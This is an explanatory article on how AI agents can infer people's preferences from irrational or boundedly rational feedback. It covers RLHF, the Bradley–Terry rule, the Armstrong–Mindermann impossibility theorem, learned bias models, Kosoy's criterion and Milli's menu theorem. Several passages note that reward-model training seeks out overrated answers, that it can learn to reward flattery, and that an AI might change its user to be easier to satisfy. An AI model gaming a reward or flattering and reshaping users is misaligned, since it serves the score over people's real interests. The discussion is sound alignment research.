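# Guarantees for aligned language-model agents when people are irrational or boundedly rational

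## What is irrational human feedback, and what would a guarantee about an agent promise?

Human feedback is the evidence from which an artificial intelligence system learns what people want. It includes people's choices, ratings and corrections. All of it contains mistakes, because people misread, tire, overlook better options, or judge the same option differently when it is worded differently. Much ordinary feedback is irrational in the sense that economists and psychologists use, meaning that it departs from what the person would choose with full information, consistent preferences and unlimited time to think.

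A guarantee about an agent is a theorem whose condition describes how people err and whose conclusion limits how badly the agent can serve them. A simple example might be that if raters pick the better of two answers more often than not, an agent trained on enough ratings will nearly always give the better answer. Even if the proof is correct, the agent can still be harmful, because real people may not meet the condition.

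### Utility, reward and policy

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much a person wants them. A traveller might give a direct flight 10, a flight with one stop 6 and no flight 0. In the classical theory, the expected utility of an uncertain option is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A fare with a 90% chance of the direct flight and a 10% chance of no flight is therefore worth 9, which beats a certain 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem behind this practice in 1944. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* explains, anyone whose preferences meet three consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility. One condition is that preferences never run in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A person who breaks the conditions may have no such utility function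 for an agent to discover.

A reward function is the numerical score that designers train or build an agent to maximise. Ideally it matches the person's utility function. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent or a person does in each situation.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text piece by piece. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts on a person's behalf over several steps, for instance by using tools. An agent asked to book a trip searches for flights, compares fares and fills in the payment form. Its policy is the rule that determines its next message or action from everything in the conversation so far, including search results. Regret is how much worse that policy does than the best possible policy, measured by the person's true utility function. If the agent books the one-stop flight when the direct one was available, its regret is 10 − 6 = 4.

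### How language models learn from ratings

Nobody can write down the utility function of a traveller, let alone of everyone who uses a language model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead trains a model to produce the kind of answers people choose in comparisons. Its three steps start from a model that already writes fluent text.

1. Engineers collect comparisons. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one.
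2. They fit a reward model, a network that gives any answer a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction: engineers take a trained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs a single number. They adjust the network until preferred answers tend to score above rejected ones. Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing.
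3. They train the original model against the reward model. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

During the third step the reward model stands in for the raters. Because its scores are most trustworthy for answers like those the raters saw, engineers usually penalise the model for drifting far from where it started. The training target is then

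average reward − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and KL stands for the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are the same. If the starting model answers a question "yes" half the time and the new model does so 73% of the time, the divergence is about 0.11. At 95% it is about 0.49.

The second step, fitting the reward model, also involves KL divergence. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), which covers the same procedure for image generators, shows that this step amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the raters' actual choices and the choices that the scores predict. The fitted scores therefore reproduce the raters' habits, including the bad ones. If raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time, a well-fitted model will favour length to the same degree, whether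 or not length helped anyone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise distinguishes the learned reward, which approximates the preferences people express, from the true reward, which stays unobserved. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly, but they keep the same rule connecting scores to choices.

### Bounded rationality

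In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected to the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, ranks every outcome and computes the best course. Simon found no evidence that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed replacing this model with a kind of rationality that fits the information and computing power that living creatures have. He later called it bounded rationality, which means choosing with limited time, attention, memory, knowledge or computation, and so often not choosing the best option.

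Satisficing means stopping at the first option that is good enough. In one of Simon's examples, a homeowner settles on an acceptable price, say $15,000, and treats any offer above it as satisfactory. Taking the first acceptable offer can be sensible because offers often arrive one at a time, and the owner must answer each before seeing the next. Simon also tried a version of this strategy on chess, where sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 sequences. By looking only for clearly winning positions and checking the opponent's replies to promising moves, Simon reduced the number of sequences to examine to fewer than 100.

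A person who rates a chatbot's answers can satisfice too. A rater with two long replies to a tax question might find the first acceptable, skim the second and pick the first. If the software shuffles the order, this habit harms good and bad answers equally, and its effect averages out over many ratings. But if one version of the model always appears first, the same habit favours that version every time.

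### Errors that lean one way

Simon's account explains why people fall short of the best choice, but not which direction their errors take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky spent decades studying that question. In *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2003) described their joint work as an attempt to map the systematic biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from the optimal ones.

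Loss aversion is the best known. Few people accept an even chance to win $150 or lose $100, although the gamble gains $25 on average. Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992 that a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. At that weight, the gamble feels like an average loss of $37.50 (0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 100). A 2024 meta-analysis cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found a lower average weight of 1.97, with a median of 1.69, but either still makes the gamble unattractive. Other experiments, with small stakes or long runs of gains and losses, found no loss aversion in people's choices. An agent designed around a fixed loss-aversion weight will be wrong about some of its users.

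Framing is the effect on people's choices of describing the same options in different words. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, and that the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise would save nobody. In this group, 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die for certain under the first, and that the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% took the certain option. If the two groups were alike, about half the students would have changed their choice with the wording.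 An agent that learned from only one group would draw a confident conclusion about its users' attitude to risk, and would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the other group.

People also overweight the present. The standard model comes from the economists David Laibson (1997) and Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999). *Intertemporal Choice* (Ericson and Laibson, 2018) illustrates the pattern with a person who picks ice cream over kale for today but kale over ice cream for tomorrow. In the model, people multiply the value of everything that happens later by a factor b, which is less than 1. (Economists write this factor as β, but it is unrelated to the β used below.) Suppose that ice cream gives 6 units of pleasure at once, kale gives 10 units of better health a day later, and b is one half. When choosing for today, the person halves only the value of the kale, compares 6 with 5, and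 eats the ice cream. When choosing for tomorrow, the person halves both values, compares 3 with 5, and picks the kale.

Researchers disagree about whether all of this is error. Ericson and Laibson prefer the term "present-focused" to "present-biased", because "bias" prejudges the behaviour as a mistake. Kahneman argued that the pain of a loss is real, and that a theory of choice that ignores such feelings leads to bad advice. Framing is harder to defend, since the outcomes in the disease problem are identical and only the words differ. The dispute matters in practice because an agent that treats loss aversion as a preference will turn down favourable gambles on its user's behalf, while one that treats it as a mistake will accept them and may expose the user to losses that the user had good reason to avoid.

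### Why a limited mind errs in a pattern

People short of time and memory save effort with shortcuts, and a shortcut fails in the same direction whenever the same circumstances recur, so the mistakes are not random. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, compared these shortcuts to the way people judge distance by clarity. Far objects usually look blurred, so the rule usually works, but people overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them in very clear air. Asking more people in the same fog does not remove the error, because they tend to overestimate too.

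One of their experiments shows the same thing in a judgement of probability. Participants read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. The odds should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of more than five, but the answers were essentially the same, because people judged how much each sketch resembled an engineer and ignored how many engineers were in the group. Even when a sketch was written to be uninformative, participants in both conditions estimated the chance at 50%.

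Kahneman gave a more general reason why framing effects cannot disappear. A person can treat two descriptions of the same thing alike only by recognising that they are equivalent, which takes effort. For example, most people have to multiply to see that 137 × 24 is 3,288. A finite mind accepts most descriptions as given, so whoever writes the description influences the choice.

A mental shortcut that causes systematic errors can still be the best use of a limited mind. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review work on resource rationality, which looks for the best way to decide when thinking takes time and effort. A person who can imagine only a few outcomes of a decision may do well to concentrate on the extreme ones, which makes their estimate less variable but biases it. The average squared error of an estimate is the square of its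 bias (how far off it is on average) plus its variance (how much it varies around its own average). If a careful method has no bias and a variance of 9, and a shortcut has a bias of 1 and a variance of 4, the shortcut's average squared error is 1² + 4 = 5, compared with 9 for the careful method, so a person making a single judgement should use the shortcut.

The ranking reverses for an agent that averages the judgements of 100 such people. Averaging independent judgements divides the variance by 100 but does not change the bias, so the careful method now has an error of 0.09 and the shortcut an error of 1.04. A shortcut that makes each person more accurate can therefore make an agent that learns from many people less accurate.

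### Noisy-rational choice and the Bradley–Terry rule

To infer what people want from what they choose, an agent needs a human model, an assumption about how behaviour follows from wants. The most common one in this field is noisy-rational choice, also known as Boltzmann rationality or quantal response. People choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × utility):

P(choose a) = exp(β × U(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × U(x)) over every option x

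Here U is the utility function and β the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. As β grows, mistakes become rarer, and in the limit the person always takes the best option. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that the formula models a person who is unable to optimise the true reward, not one who is still learning.

With only two options, a and b, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β × U(a)) gives

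P(choose a over b) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (U(a) − U(b))))

If the two utilities are 1 and 0 and β is 1, a person picks the better option with probability 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. Raising β to 3 raises this to 95%. Widening the gap between the utilities has the same effect. With β back at 1, the probability is 52% for a gap of 0.1 and more than 99% for a gap of 5. Under this formula, then, people seldom go wrong when a lot is at stake, which is an optimistic assumption.

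RLHF uses this rule. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, with a score r for each item in place of β × U. Economists call the same expression the binary logit model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that fitting a reward model is the same as estimating such a choice model from data. The comparisons determine only the product of β and utility, so a careful rater with mild preferences can produce the same choices as a careless rater with strong ones. More fundamentally, no number of choices can separate what people want from how they err without an added assumption.

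When the assumption holds, the method copes well with mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* shows that each comparison affects the scores during training with a weight of one minus the probability that the reward model already gave to the rater's choice. If the reward model gives a 95% probability to raters picking answer A, a rater who picks A has weight 0.05, and a rater who mistakenly picks B has weight 0.95 in the opposite direction. If 95 raters in 100 do pick A, the total weights are 95 × 0.05 and 5 × 0.95, which are equal, so the scores don't change. The reward model also learns how far apart the two scores should be from how often raters make mistakes.

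Real choices fit the formula only roughly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard practice treats β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, and proposes varying it so that less trustworthy comparisons count for less. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, observe that noisy-rational models predict well when people are close to optimal but fail when people are systematically suboptimal. Ho and Griffiths report that, on a data set of choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles, an unconstrained neural network predicted people's decisions better than every existing psychological theory, including expected utility with noise. A mixture of the classic theories did as well as the network. Better human models therefore exist, at least for gambles, but noisy-rational choice remains in use largely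 because it is simple, applies to any set of options, and makes theorems tractable.

### When more raters help and when they hurt

Collecting more judgements of the same kind averages out random errors, which vary from one judgement to the next, but does not remove systematic errors, which go in the same direction each time.

Suppose raters compare two answers independently, and each has a 60% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right about 75% of the time with 11 raters, about 98% with 101, and almost always with 1,001. Now suppose each rater has a 60% chance of picking the worse answer, perhaps because it is more flattering or sounds more certain. The majority will then be wrong about 98% of the time with 101 raters, and with 1,001 its chance of being right is less than one in a billion. In this case, adding raters makes the result less accurate, and the narrow margin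 of error makes the wrong answer look reliable.

The 98% also depends on the raters making their errors independently. If all 101 rely on the same misleading web page, they are closer to one rater than to 101, and the figure no longer applies, even if each rater is right on most questions.

For each of the two crowds, a reward model gives the higher score to the answer that most people chose. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 60% win rate puts the better answer about 0.41 points ahead, and a 40% win rate puts it 0.41 points behind. In the second case, the next stage of RLHF trains the language model towards the worse answer. Adjusting β cannot fix this, because for every β above zero, the noisy-rational formula predicts that people choose the better option more than half the time. A learner that relies on the formula can therefore only conclude that people who usually choose the worse answer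 want it.

### The parts of a guarantee

Every theorem about an agent and its fallible users makes some assumption about those users. Training an LLM agent with RLHF also involves an assumption about people, because it uses the Bradley–Terry rule to turn their comparisons into scores, though this assumption may not be written down anywhere. Some theorems instead assume that people err at a known rate, that their errors stay within some limit, or that they can at least judge small questions correctly.

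The conclusion of a theorem concerns some quantity. Four of them recur.

| Quantity | Meaning | In an LLM agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inferred preferences | Distance between what the agent takes a person to want and what the person wants | How far the reward model's scores stray from the user's utilities |
| Regret | Shortfall from the best possible policy, by the person's true utility function | How much worse the booked flight is than the best one available |
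| Deference | Whether the agent lets a person correct or stop it | Whether it halts when the user cancels in the middle of a task |
| Correctness of a verdict | Whether a judge reaches the right answer | Whether a person who checks the agent's work accepts it only when it is sound |

Limiting one of these quantities does not limit the others. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible answers. It is exactly right about 999 of them, the best of which is worth 10, but it gives a score of 12 to the remaining answer, which is worth 0. The average error is only 0.012, but an agent that maximises the score picks the worthless answer, and its regret is 10, the largest possible. Training against a reward model searches for high scores, so it finds overrated answers like this one.

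Theorems also differ in whether they limit regret on average, with high probability, or in every case. An agent that makes the ideal booking 99 times in 100, and costs its user $5,000 the other time, has an average regret of $50. Its regret on a given booking is zero with 99% probability, but the smallest limit that always holds is $5,000. A user who can book only once, or cannot afford to lose $5,000, has most reason to ask for the limit that always holds.

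For example, a result from *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry rule. It bounds the error in the inferred reward gaps, squared and added up over the comparisons collected so far. With probability at least 1 − δ, this total stays below a constant times log(N × T ÷ δ), where N is the number of candidate reward functions, T is the number of rounds of data collection, and δ is a small failure probability that the analyst chooses. Because a logarithm grows slowly, the bound on the average squared error per comparison shrinks quickly as comparisons accumulate. With a million candidates and δ at 1%, going from a thousand rounds to a million raises the bound on the total by about a quarter, so the bound on the average falls nearly 800-fold.

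The 1% covers bad luck in the data, such as an unusual run of careless ratings, but not the possibility that people break the Bradley–Terry rule. If raters lean towards flattering answers, a million rounds will give a very precise estimate of the reward function that best explains their choices, and that function will reward flattery.

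## Can a person's preferences be inferred without assuming how rational they are?

An agent that relies on the Bradley–Terry rule mistakes its raters' systematic errors for their wishes. Dropping the rule and having the agent learn both what people want and how they err does not fully solve this, because observed behaviour alone can never determine both, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The agent has to start with some assumption about how behaviour follows from wants, and it cannot use the behaviour to check whether that assumption is right.

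### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, biases included. The person's behaviour is the policy π = p(R). An agent that watches the person learns π and has to infer p and R from it.

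Suppose someone can have cake or fruit for dessert and eats cake every day. If fruit has a reward of 0, at least three pairs of a reward for cake and an assumption about how rational the person is fit this behavior.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for cake | What a helpful agent would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake lover | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | Buy cake |
| Perverse cake hater | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | Keep cake out of the house |
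| Creature of habit | Picks cake, whatever the rewards | 0 | Nothing, because the person does not mind |

All three pairs predict that the person will choose cake again tomorrow. Watching the person in new situations does not show which pair is correct either. If the person chooses chocolate over cake, the cake lover must love chocolate more than cake, the cake hater must hate chocolate more than cake, and the creature of habit must also have a habit of choosing chocolate over cake.

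For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Any reward function therefore fits any behaviour if the planner can be chosen freely.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inferring a person's reward function from their choices. First, adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, is harmless because it doesn't change how the person ranks outcomes. Second, a rational person's choices in one setting may fit several reward functions, but observing the person in enough different settings narrows these down. More settings don't help when the planner (the process that turns rewards into choices) is unknown, because the planner also determines what the person chooses in each new setting.

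The agent cannot calculate how likely the behaviour is under a given reward function until it has assigned probabilities to the planners. Suppose the agent initially believes that the person is equally likely to love or hate cake, and that people are rational with probability 99% and perverse with probability 1%. After seeing the person eat cake once, it concludes with 99% confidence that the person loves cake, and that confidence comes entirely from its starting assumption about rationality. Seeing the person eat cake on a thousand more days leaves the figure at 99%, because a rational person who loves cake and a perverse person who hates it would both eat it every day.

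### How badly an ignorant agent can do

Armstrong and Mindermann also bound the regret of an agent that makes no assumption about the planner, using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy the agent follows, there is a reward function that fits the person's behaviour and for which the agent's regret is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment:

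max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

In this formula, π is the agent's policy. The bound holds because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Some R has the widest gap, M, between the values of its best and worst policies. The agent's regret under that R is how far its policy's value falls below the best. The worst policy for R is the best one for −R, so the agent's regret under −R is how far its policy's value under R is above the worst. These two distances add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

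In the cake example, cake gives a reward of 1 if the person loves it and −1 if they hate it, while fruit gives 0 either way. An agent that serves cake every day has a daily regret of 0 if the person loves cake and 1 if they hate it. An agent that alternates daily between cake and fruit has an average regret of ½ in both cases, which is the lowest worst-case average any policy can guarantee.

The bound describes the worst case, not how likely that case is. Nobody seriously believes that people always choose what they hate. An agent could do better than the bound if it had a principled reason to give such perverse explanations little weight, and the obvious candidate is that they seem contrived.

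### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

In other settings, preferring simple explanations often deals with this kind of problem. Infinitely many rules produce the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, including rules that give 77 next, but "add two" is the shortest. This preference is known as Occam's razor. Its formal version measures an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. An agent could then look for the simplest pair (p, R) that fits the person's behaviour.

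Armstrong and Mindermann show that this search favours useless answers. They construct three degenerate pairs, which fit any behaviour without explaining it:

- an indifferent planner, which outputs the person's policy whatever the reward function, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person would in fact do and 0 for anything else;
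- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person would in fact do and 0 for anything else.

The greedy pair implies that a person who misses a train wanted to miss it, and the anti-greedy pair implies that a person who catches a train would have preferred any other outcome.

These degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the person's behaviour. A program containing a fitting pair can produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward function. This step adds little code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few lines of code can also turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs, so those pairs can't be much more complex than the behaviour. Suppose the shortest program for the behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long and each of these conversions adds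 200 bits. Every fitting pair then needs at least 999,800 bits, and each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200.

Another problem remains even if the agent somehow rules these pairs out. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R. This reversed pair takes only two more minus signs to write than the true one, and an agent that adopts it will work against everything the person wants.

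Under the usual formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit halves an explanation's starting probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair starts out about a thousand times less likely than the true one. This gives some protection, but it depends on the programming language used to describe the planners, because the perverse planner is shorter in a language whose basic instruction is "find the minimum".

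### Does the argument hold?

The theorem about simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the true pair is the simplest in a language that encodes it as the single symbol "0". Designing such a language would require already knowing the true pair. To exclude such languages, they restrict the claim to "reasonable" languages, meaning those that can express six basic operations briefly, such as negating a reward function or picking the action with the highest score. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

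The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the person's policy perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. No real agent knows this much, and an agent with less data could rule out even less. What the person says does not solve the problem either. If the cake eater says "I hate cake but can't stop", that is more behaviour to interpret, and taking it as sincere requires an assumption about how what people say depends on what they want.

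The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence from inside a person's head might still help reveal their preferences. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it exceeds one half. Another estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half, because this Alice wants Bob to win. Both programs make the same choice in the example hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell which Alice wants to win. A brain has no labelled variables like those in the code, so a scientist would first have to work out which brain activity stands for "chance of winning".

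The weakest step is the claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account has to record the size of every bias. Experiments have found, for example, that thinking of the last digits of their social security number changes what people will pay for goods, and that the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people disagree about which choices are rational, and have searched for centuries without finding a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour.

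These arguments show that a sensible pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than the degenerate pairs. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that generates it may work by representing the person's goals and reasoning, much as the shortest description of the planets' movements uses the law of gravity. In that case the sensible pair would be as simple as any, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because their programs would contain it. Nobody knows whether this is so, and a brain may contain nothing that corresponds to a single reward function. Even if the conjecture is false, the degenerate and reversed pairs are only slightly more complex than the sensible one, so simplicity gives little basis for choosing between opposite accounts of what someone wants.

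Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not fix the approach. The indifferent planner runs as fast as a program that simply produces the behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the other degenerate pairs can be made almost as fast.

Yet people constantly infer one another's preferences, and they often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, they must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for these beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The Bradley–Terry rule is one, because it excludes the rater who prefers the worse answer and picks it on purpose. The practical question is which normative assumptions are true of real people but still strong enough to identify what they want.

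### Assuming a known family of biases

One option is to list the ways people go wrong and let the agent work out which apply. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and a pull towards immediate rewards. In its model, a person divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + k × d, where k measures impatience. The person therefore plans to wait but changes their mind when the day comes, as in the choice between ice cream and kale.

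The model has two kinds of impatient people. Alice is naive and expects her future self to stick to her plans. She sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A model that leaves out impatience can only explain Alice's route as chance, because she started closer to another branch of the doughnut shop.

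Evans and colleagues gave their program a record of three walks by one person, who went to the doughnut shop twice and once took a longer route to the café. The program estimated a 0.59 probability that the person prefers the café, while a version that did not allow for the person's impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same walks, 54% judged that the person prefers the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. The program and the people agreed, but both results were close to even, and the experiment had no independent record of what the walker wanted.

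The method can also leave several explanations plausible. Beth's detour fits a person who resists doughnuts, but if the nearby noodle shop is closed, it also fits someone who wanted noodles and did not know it was closed. Evans and colleagues consider this a strength because the agent stays uncertain when it should.

A person's bias can make their preferences easier to infer, provided the bias is modeled correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person who has to move near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, and so reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals their preference.

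An agent can do harm when a person has a bias that is missing from the list. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, but an agent whose list contains only impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again. Evans and colleagues prove no bound on this kind of damage, although bounds exist for human models that are nearly right.

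### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could in principle learn any bias without being given a list of them. To get around the impossibility theorem, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption is not enough, because the reversed pair also satisfies it. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks.

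The experiments tested the idea on simulated people moving around small grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The twelve kinds of people included impatient, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident ones, each with and without random errors. An agent then planned with the reward function it had inferred, and its score was the percentage of the maximum reward it earned.

| What the agent assumed | Average score |
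|---|---|
| The person is optimal | 67.0% |
| The person is noisy-rational | 79.7% |
| The same planner across tasks, with known rewards in some | 89.5% |
| The same planner across tasks, and close to optimal | 86.4% |
| The same planner across tasks, and nothing more | 2.6% |

The agent that assumed nothing about people's competence almost completely failed to infer their preferences, as expected from the theorem, but it was the best at predicting their actions. On new grids with the walls moved, it predicted the simulated optimal person's actions 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the agent that assumed near-optimality.

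A human model that predicts people's actions better can be worse at inferring their goals, so checking a model only by its predictions can be misleading. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, proves this with a small example that has two possible goals, three possible actions and nine observations. One model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the other does, but it assigns a probability of 12.5% to the correct set of goals behind those actions, compared with 14.8% for the weaker predictor.

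Shah and colleagues were lukewarm about learned planners. For an optimal person, an agent with an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1% and the neural planners about 87%, so the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results are more favorable to the method. When people also made random errors, the exact planner, which assumed no such errors, scored as low as 8.7%, while the learned planner with some known rewards never scored below 79%. Better networks should reduce the inaccuracy, but they cannot remove the need for an assumption about competence. The study did not include real people, and no theorem guarantees that near-optimality is enough for them.

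### Favouring what the person is good at achieving

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a mathematical criterion that does not need a list of biases. The idea is to credit a person with the goals that their behaviour serves unusually well. It builds on an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores a policy by the reward it earns on average across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Kosoy's version also searches for the utility function. In its simplest form, the score of a policy π is

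g(π) = max over U of [ min K(π′) − K(U) ]

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility, by U, as π does. The first term is therefore the length of the shortest program that serves U as well as the person does. It is large when the person's success at U is hard to match by simple means. The second term penalises utility functions that are themselves complicated. The utility function with the highest score is the best candidate for what the person wants.

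Suppose a person's behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, and one candidate goal, such as staying healthy, takes 100. Suppose also that no program shorter than 700 bits serves that goal as well as the person does.

| Candidate utility function | Shortest program that does as well | Length of the utility function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay healthy | 700 | 100 | 600 |
| Do exactly what this person does | at most 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 0 or less |
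| Indifferent to everything | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Become as unhealthy as possible | about 0 | about 100 | about −100 |

The criterion rejects the degenerate explanations and, more importantly, the reversed one, in which a person who looks after their health is trying to ruin it and failing. It rejects the reversed explanation because almost any random behavior would ruin the person's health faster. The criterion also handles the cake eater sensibly. "Always take the cake" is a very short program, so no utility function can score much above zero, and the agent should conclude that the habit alone reveals very little about the person's preferences.

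The normative assumption is that people are good at getting what they want, relative to the complexity of their behaviour. It could fail for someone who plans skilfully around a craving they would rather not have. The results proved so far are also modest. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is perfectly optimal for two computable utility functions, the two must agree locally up to a change of scale. This is false as stated, because one cannot infer from an agent's behaviour how it values outcomes that follow an action it never takes. A repaired version may be true, but perfectly optimal agents need help least, and for imperfect people there is no bound on how wrong the inferred utility function could be. No program can compute K exactly, so a practical agent would also need an approximation.

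Kosoy's plan for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation, relies on this criterion. The AI would search its model of the world for computations that score highly as agents. It would identify its user as the agent that has a close two-way influence with it when it first starts running. It would then infer the user's utility function from the user's past and pursue that function with more computing power than the user has. Using only the past removes the AI's incentive to change the user into someone easier to satisfy. The plan is an informal specification, and its guarantee of alignment depends on several unproved conjectures.

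### Asking a more revealing question

An agent that can choose what to observe may need only a weaker assumption about the person's rationality. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. The agent tries to learn how the person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. The paper proves that uncertain cases can reveal this trade-off exactly, even when the person decides suboptimally, and calculates how many decisions the agent must see. Given the impossibility theorem, such a result must still restrict how the person errs.

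Milli proves a result of this kind for temptation, using a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each item has a commitment utility c, which is how much the person wants it on reflection, and a temptation utility t. Faced with a menu, the person picks the item with the highest c + t. Beforehand, the person values a whole menu at

(highest c + t on the menu) − (highest t on the menu)

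Suppose salad has c = 4 and t = 0, and cake has c = 1 and t = 5. At a restaurant that serves both, the person eats cake, because c + t is 6 for cake and 4 for salad. But the value of that menu is 6 − 5 = 1, while a menu with only salad is worth 4. Someone who knows this about themselves will book a restaurant that serves only salad.

An agent that sees only what the person eats can never discover the preference for salad. Milli proves that, however many such choices the agent observes, another set of utilities fits them all and reverses how the person ranks the items on reflection. In the example, giving salad c = 1 and t = 3, and cake c = 4 and t = 2, leaves both totals unchanged but ranks cake above salad on reflection. The reversed pair therefore also arises in a model where the person is tempted but not perverse.

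An agent can infer a person's preferences without assuming how rational they are by asking them to compare menus. Suppose the agent asks the person to rank three menus: one with only salad, one with only cake, and one with both. If the person prefers the salad menu to the menu with both, and is indifferent between the menu with both and the cake menu, then cake is the more tempting item and the one they would eat if offered both. Repeating this for other pairs gives the agent a full ranking of the items by temptation and another by what the person would eat. The value of a menu depends only on the top item in each ranking, so the 1,023 possible menus of 10 items fall into at most 55 groups, and the agent only has to sort the groups. Milli's theorem is that for n items, the agent can recover the person's preferences over all menus with a number of comparisons proportional to n² log n, or n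 log n if an approximate ranking is enough.

The theorem covers a systematic error that observing more ordinary choices could not correct, but it assumes that the person accurately foresees their own temptation and answers the menu questions without mistakes. Beth, who walks round the doughnut shop, foresees her temptation. Alice doesn't foresee hers, so she would see no harm in a menu with doughnuts on it, and the agent would learn the wrong preferences from her answers. The model also treats reflective preferences as settled, which excludes people still finding out what they like.

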